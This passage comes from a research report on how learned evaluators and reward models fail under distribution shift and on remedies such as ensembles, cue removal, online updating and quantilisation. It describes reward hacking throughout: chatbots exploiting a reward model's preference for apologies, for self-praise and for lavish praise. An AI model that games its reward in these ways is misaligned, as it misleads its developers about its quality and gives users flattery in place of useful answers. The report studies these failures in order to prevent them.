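4. Read the cases with the highest scores. If the system will pick the best of 100 answers, the top 1% matter most.

The second step can take hundreds of labeled pairs. With 100 pairs, the standard error of a validity near 0.5 is five percentage points, so a measured validity of 0.45 could easily be chance. With 400 pairs, the standard error is 2.5 points, just small enough for 0.45 to be convincing evidence that the true validity is below 0.5.

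In the second drawer study, the last step would have quickly exposed the problem. Of the 16 attempts that Robometer scored highest, among almost 21,000 by the initial and trained policies, 13 were wrong-drawer failures. The third step also required little labelling, since Luo and colleagues needed between 120 and 512 labelled attempts. On a physical robot, a person could label that many by watching the videos.

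A developer who changes the evaluator has to repeat the check. *Reward Bias Substitution* warns that suppressing one cue shifts optimisation pressure to others, and that tests on a fixed set of answers miss this shift. It recommends measuring features of the trained chatbot's own answers, including features that the change did not target.

Experiments support the individual steps, but no published study appears to have applied all four to one evaluator and compared the prediction with what happened later. The procedure should also work for a value function, with plans replacing answers and the rewards they earn replacing labels, but this has not been tested either.

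### What a check before training cannot detect

Reweighting applies only to behaviour the initial policy already produces, but real training can create new behaviour. Even existing behaviour may be too rare to appear in a sample. If a failure never appears in 512 sampled attempts, its true rate could still be as high as about 0.6%.

A failure that does not appear during one training run may appear in another. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gave an AI judge one of several biases, such as a preference for answers that praise themselves, and trained language models on its scores. In two of eight settings, the model never exploited the bias. The researchers suspect that the favoured behaviour was too rare at the start and that the model might have found it with much longer training. According to *Checking the Checkers* (2026),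 a model cannot exploit a reward error if it is too weak to produce the behaviour that triggers the error. A reward model that was safe for one chatbot may therefore fail with a more capable one.

Tests also miss failures in settings that nobody sampled. For example, a developer who tested Robometer only on the stacking placement with the target second would have approved it, but the reward model fails when the two cubes swap places.

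## What makes a fast evaluation more reliable in a new environment?

Checks before training can miss failures, so developers also try to build evaluators that make fewer errors after a shift, or to limit the harm from those errors. Each remedy suits some kinds of shift, and several can make matters worse under others.

### Averaging several reward models

An ensemble is a group of reward models whose scores a developer combines, usually by averaging them. It works like tallying, with models in place of cues. Suppose that each model's error has a variance of 1, and that the errors of any two models on the same answer have a correlation of c. The average of k models then has an error variance of

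c + (1 − c) / k.

If five models have equal error variance, averaging them reduces that variance to 0.2 of a single model's when their errors are independent, but only to 0.6 when the errors have a correlation of 0.5. At that correlation, averaging more models cannot reduce it below 0.5.

Averaging is most useful when a system picks the highest of many estimates. With ten equally good actions, averaging five models reduces the expected overestimate from about 1.5 to about 0.7 if the errors are independent, and to about 1.2 if their correlation is 0.5.

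Some methods also lower an answer's score when the models' scores for it differ, as Huang, Xia and colleagues (2026) describe in *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics*. Suppose five models give one answer scores of 6, 1, 2, 1 and 2, and all give another answer a 2. The first has the higher average (2.4), but subtracting the standard deviation of its scores leaves only about 0.5, so the second answer ranks higher. This penalty doesn't help if all five models overrate a padded answer by the same amount, because their scores don't differ.

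Models trained on the same comparisons often share errors of this kind. For example, the five copies of a reward model that differed only in their random seeds all learned to prefer elaborate style. According to the title of a 2023 paper by Jacob Eisenstein and colleagues, cited in *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026), ensembles "mitigate but do not eliminate reward hacking". Members with different training data or base models should share fewer errors than copies that differ only in seed. But if the members measure different qualities, averaging them equally has the same weakness as tallying when those qualities conflict.

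### Removing unwanted cues

A developer who knows which cue is misleading can sometimes remove it. Luo and colleagues did this by resetting the objects that their robot should not have moved, and Shapira and colleagues propose a penalty for agreeing with the user. Yang and colleagues try to remove misleading cues without specifying them in advance.

A reward model turns a question and answer into a list of numbers, its internal representation, and computes the score from that list. Yang and colleagues split the representation into two parts and compute the score from only the first. A separate small network is trained to predict people's choices from the second part, while training adjusts the split to make those predictions fail. Another network must reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that training cannot discard information. A penalty also limits how much information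 each part carries.

To test the method, the researchers added a useless cue, the phrase "Sure, here is the response:", to 80% of the preferred answers and 20% of the rejected ones in the training data. Among pairs in which only one answer had the phrase, its validity was therefore 0.64 / (0.64 + 0.04), or 94%. In the test data, they added it to 30% of both kinds of answer, which reduced its validity to 50%.

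| Reward model | Accuracy without the planted phrase | Accuracy with it |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 70.6% | 59.2% |
| InfoRM, which only limits information | 70.8% | 66.8% |
| Split representation | 72.3% | 70.6% |

The phrase appeared in only one of the two answers in 42% of test pairs. A model that always followed the phrase in those pairs, and kept the standard model's usual accuracy on the rest, would have scored about 62%. The standard model scored slightly lower, while the split model was almost unaffected.

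It is less clear why the split works. Nothing in the training objective marks the phrase as irrelevant. The phrase predicts people's choices in the training data, so using it improves the score's fit. The adversarial network also pushes such predictive information out of the second part, so one would expect the phrase to end up in the part that determines the score. The limit on information may explain some of the benefit, since InfoRM also lost less accuracy than the standard model.

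The experiment tests what happens when a cue becomes useless, but not whether the model is protected against a cue that reverses direction. Removing a cue also makes the evaluation worse if the cue is informative in the new environment, as happened with the reward models whose length bias was overcorrected. The split model's average score hardly varied with length on maths answers, which is an advantage only where length is only weakly related to quality.

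Yang and colleagues also trained a language model against each reward model. Before this training, the language model solved 66.9% of problems on two familiar maths tests.

| Reward model | Accuracy on pairs | Problems solved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 67.9% | 67.8% |
| InfoRM | 66.1% | 48.0% |
| GoalRM, another rival method | 68.3% | 72.5% |
| Split representation | 70.1% | 74.0% |

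The reward models' accuracies differ by only 4 percentage points, but the results of training against them differ by 26. This is further evidence that similarly accurate evaluators can lead to very different results under optimisation. InfoRM was fairly resistant to the planted phrase, but training against it still gave the worst results of the four, so resistance to one cue does not guarantee resistance to others.

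### Updating the evaluator during training

Huang and colleagues describe a reward model that had learned to score apologies highly. The chatbot learned to exploit this and kept apologising until training collapsed. A fixed reward model cannot adapt to such a change in the chatbot's behaviour, and retraining the whole model after every step would take too many resources.

Their method gives the reward model access to the chatbot's hidden states, the internal activity that accompanies each answer. These states contain some information about whether an answer exploits the reward model. The researchers sorted answers by hand into exploiting and ordinary ones, then measured how similar their hidden states were on average. The similarity was 0.67 among exploiting answers, 0.75 among ordinary ones, and 0.45 between the two groups.

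At each training step on the dialogue task, the chatbot writes eight answers to every question. Without any human labeling, the method treats the highest-scoring answer as preferred to the lowest-scoring one. It then uses these pairs and the latest hidden states to update a small part of the reward model. An extra term in the objective widens the gaps between scores.

The reward model's accuracy on held-out comparisons from UltraFeedback, a data set labelled by GPT-4, rose from 72.3% to 77.4% when the researchers trained it alongside one chatbot, and to 78.6% with another. The second chatbot's length-corrected win rate in a standard test was 34.5% with joint training, 28.4% when the reward model stayed fixed, 31.0% when the reward model was updated without hidden states, and 25.4% when random noise replaced the hidden states.

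These gains are substantial, but the method uses the reward model's own scores as labels, even when those scores are wrong. If an empty apology scores 2 and a useful answer scores 1, the update treats the apology as the better answer and pushes their scores further apart. Although hidden states may show that the apology is unusual, no label marks it as bad. The method should help where the top-scoring answer is usually better than the bottom-scoring one and reinforce the error where it is usually worse, though the second prediction is untested. In their survey of reward hacking, Wang and colleagues likewise warn that evaluators and the systems they train can come to share blind spots.

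Huang and colleagues also prove a bound on the reward model's error. The bound has one term for the quality of the internal representation and another that grows with the distribution shift. Hidden states reduce only the first term, so the theorem gives no reason to expect the method to remove the error due to the shift.

The flu forecasts worked instead because each week brought a new measurement of the illness itself. The equivalent for a chatbot would be to have people regularly compare its current answers. These comparisons could reveal a reversed cue or a changed criterion, if the raters can judge the answers.

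### Accepting what is good enough

Another approach is to keep the evaluator unchanged and rely less on its highest scores. The KL penalty already does this to some extent, although in Gao and colleagues' experiments it worked much like stopping training early.

Herbert Simon described an older alternative, satisficing, in which a person searches through options one at a time and takes the first that is good enough. Someone selling a house, for example, might set a minimum price and accept the first offer that meets it. Simon proposed satisficing for people who cannot know all their options in advance, but it is also useful when the evaluation is faulty, because an absurdly high score gives an option no advantage over one that just meets the minimum.

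In 2015, Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed quantilisation, a related method for AI systems. MIRI's *New paper* (2015) introduces the problem with the example of a system that tries to make money on the stock market without regard for whether this causes a crash. A quantiliser starts from a trusted distribution of actions, ranks them by score and picks at random from the top fraction q. No action can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was in the trusted distribution. If q is 10%, a harmful action with a probability of 0.2% can rise to at most 2%.

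The earlier example of lavish praise shows what this can achieve. In that example, 80% of answers make corrections and score 1, 0.2% contain lavish praise and score 3, and the rest score 0.

| How the system chooses | Chance of choosing the praise |
|---|---|
| First answer that scores at least 1 | 0.2% |
| Random answer from the top 10% | 2% |
| Best of 1,000 answers | 86% |
| Random answer from the top 0.2% | 100% |
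| First answer that scores at least 2 | 100% |

Both methods work well with a modest standard and fail completely with a demanding one. *Embedded Agency* (2019) objects that a designer using quantilisation can keep raising the standard and see apparent improvement until the system fails, possibly without warning. It also asks where a trusted distribution would come from, and notes that a quantiliser has no particular reason to build other agents that quantilise.

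A shift makes the first of these questions harder. If answers with lavish praise rose from 0.2% to 5% of the chatbot's output, replacing other agreeing answers, they would make up half of the top 10%. The first answer to score at least 1 would contain lavish praise about 6% of the time. The cap on how much an action's probability can grow would still hold, but it would apply to a much larger starting probability.

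*Bounded Rationality for LLMs* (2025) applies satisficing to conflicts between goals. Its method, SITAlign, maximises one reward, such as helpfulness, while keeping others, such as harmlessness, above a threshold. It works as the chatbot writes and requires no retraining. For each next word or word fragment, it compares ten candidates by estimating how a full answer using each one would score on every reward. It gives a secondary reward more weight when that reward risks missing its threshold.

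To test whether a harmlessness threshold made sense, the researchers had GPT-4 judge answers with harmlessness scores from −36 to 0. GPT-4 rated more than 90% of those scoring at least −12 as harmless. With a harmlessness threshold, SITAlign beat a leading method for combining rewards by a margin of 22.3% in GPT-4's judgements of helpfulness. The other method did better on harmlessness, so SITAlign's lead partly reflects a different trade-off between helpfulness and harmlessness.

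SITAlign applies Simon's idea of satisficing only to the secondary rewards. It still maximises the main reward, so any errors in that reward can still be exploited. The thresholds also apply to an average over possible continuations, so a very safe continuation can offset an unsafe one. The link between a score of −12 and harmlessness comes from one chatbot's answers and could change with another's. The SITAlign paper does not test whether satisficing reduces overoptimisation.

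### Choosing when to reason at length

A system could also use its fast evaluation for ordinary cases and reason carefully about the rest. In the toolbox that Levine and colleagues propose, following an established rule takes little computation, while simulating how the affected people would bargain takes more but should come closer to what they would agree to. The system should pick the method with the highest expected mutual benefit after a deduction for the computation it uses.

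Levine and colleagues tested this idea by prompting four language models in four ways on 240 decisions that an AI agent might face. One example is whether to open a colleague's protected file when the colleague is unreachable. In the easy half, a common rule and a simulated bargain lead to the same decision. In the hard half, breaking the rule would benefit everyone affected, including the person the rule normally protects.

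| Prompt | Easy cases | Hard cases | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer directly | Nearly perfect | Less accurate | Very low |
| Follow rules | Nearly perfect | Low accuracy | Low |
| Simulate a bargain | Nearly perfect | Nearly perfect | Highest |
| Choose a method first | Nearly perfect | Between the rule and the bargain | Intermediate |

The last prompt told the models to consider how unusual the situation was and how much was at stake. They tended to use rules for easy cases and simulated a bargain more often for hard ones. The smallest model, o4-mini, gained the most.

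The experiment shows that language models can adjust their effort when the difference between cases is fairly clear. It is weaker evidence that bargaining produces better decisions, because the researchers labelled the right answers by the same standard that the bargaining prompt told the models to use. They also wrote every case to be either easy or hard, whereas a shift in a learned evaluator may be much harder to detect.

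### The selection problem

Suppose a mistake reduces reward by 100 units and careful reasoning reduces it by 10. If the fast evaluation is right 90% of the time and careful reasoning 95%, reasoning saves 5 units on average, which doesn't justify the 10 it uses. After a shift, the fast evaluation might be right only 60% of the time, and reasoning would save 35 units if it were still right 95% of the time. But a system that still assumes the fast evaluation is 90% accurate will keep using it.

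In a 2000 commentary on Todd and Gigerenzer's work, Shanks and Lagnado argued that someone must know an environment's structure to choose the right heuristic for it, and that acquiring this knowledge may take as much effort as a simple rule saves. In most of the published simulations, researchers had chosen the heuristic beforehand. Shanks and Lagnado wanted a harder test that compared a full set of heuristics, plus a way of choosing among them, with a general-purpose learner in several environments. Distribution shift makes their objection more serious because it removes the knowledge needed to choose a heuristic.

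Todd and Gigerenzer replied that choosing a heuristic is often easier than it sounds. Each heuristic suits only certain tasks, so only a few are available at once. A person can try them in order of past success, and several may do about equally well, in which case the choice hardly matters. If the environment changes, people can learn new heuristics from experience or from one another.

The three-cue example shows where this reply holds. Take-the-best and tallying are almost equally accurate at first, so the choice between them hardly matters. If the first cue's validity then drops to 0.3, someone choosing by past success would still pick take-the-best, even though it now does much worse than tallying.

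In this example, feedback can quickly correct the choice of rule, except when the choice makes little difference to accuracy. After the drop, the rules disagree in 33% of pairs, and tallying is right in 89% of those disagreements. Thirty pairs with known outcomes would give about ten disagreements, and tallying would be right in most of those ten more than 99% of the time. If the first cue weakened only to 0.7, tallying would be right in 60% of disagreements, and a developer might need almost 500 pairs to be reasonably sure which rule was better. But the wrong choice would then lower accuracy by only about four percentage points.

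The calculation assumes that someone finds out which option was really better. An agent with a value function often finds out because it receives a reward, although it learns nothing about the actions it avoids and may learn too late about an irreversible one. A reward model usually gets no such feedback. Its developers would have to pay for new labels, and no experiment has tested how quickly they could use those labels to identify the better of two reward models after a shift.

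### Detecting unfamiliar cases

A system could instead look for signs that a case differs from its training data, such as disagreement within an ensemble. This requires no new labels. Another method that Huang and colleagues describe compares an answer's internal representation with those of the training answers. Such checks might catch gibberish, but they are unlikely to catch a familiar cue whose meaning has changed. A 300-word answer looks ordinary whether its length comes from useful detail or from padding. Similarly, if the developers change their policy on lock-picking, the questions and answers still look the same.

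Strong optimisation also requires very reliable detection. Suppose a detector removes 90% of the answers with lavish praise before the system picks the best of 1,000. The chance that it picks one of these answers falls from 86% to 18%, which is still high given that they make up only 0.2% of the chatbot's output.

### When reasoning repeats the error

Longer reasoning helps if it brings in information that the fast evaluation lacks. For example, a system can run a program instead of judging whether the code looks right. It can also simulate a bargain to consider questions that a rule leaves out, such as whether the owner of a file would agree to its use.

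The reasoning can make the choice worse if it only generates more options and scores them with the same evaluator. In the praise example, looking at more answers only gives the system more chances to find one the evaluator overrates.

The Go experiments partly test this. More search made one version of KataGo lose to its attacker less often but did not stop the losses, probably because some of the lines it searched still ended before the capture and relied on the network's mistaken estimate. For language models, researchers could keep a faulty reward model fixed and compare three uses of extra computation: generating more answers, reasoning longer about the same answers, and checking facts that are not in the reward model's input.

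### Remedies and the shifts they address

The expected benefits in this table follow from the arguments above, and the experiments have not yet measured them directly.

| Remedy | Kind of shift | Measured benefit | Expected benefit | Fails when |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ensemble | New cases on which the models disagree | Less reward hacking, but some remains | More benefit from models with different training data | The models share an error |
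| Split representation | A cue loses its validity | Accuracy fell by 1.7 points instead of 11.4 | Some protection if a cue reverses | The removed cue is informative in the new environment |
| Updating from the evaluator's own scores | Answers change during training | Accuracy rose from 72% to 77–79% | Fewer exploited errors | The highest-scoring answers are already worse |
| Regular new labels | A cue reverses or the criterion changes | Lower error in flu forecasts | The same for reward models | Raters cannot judge the answers |
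| Thresholds for secondary goals | Answers involve more trade-offs | More helpful answers above a set level of harmlessness | Less overoptimisation of the secondary rewards | The threshold no longer marks acceptable answers |
| Quantilisation | Optimisation favours rare, overrated actions | Some gains in simulated environments | A limit on how much more likely any action becomes | Harmful actions are already common |
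| Choosing when to reason at length | Unusual cases that a rule does not fit | Better decisions than rules alone on hard cases, with less computation than always bargaining | Fewer errors after a shift | The case looks ordinary, or the reasoning relies on the same faulty evaluation |
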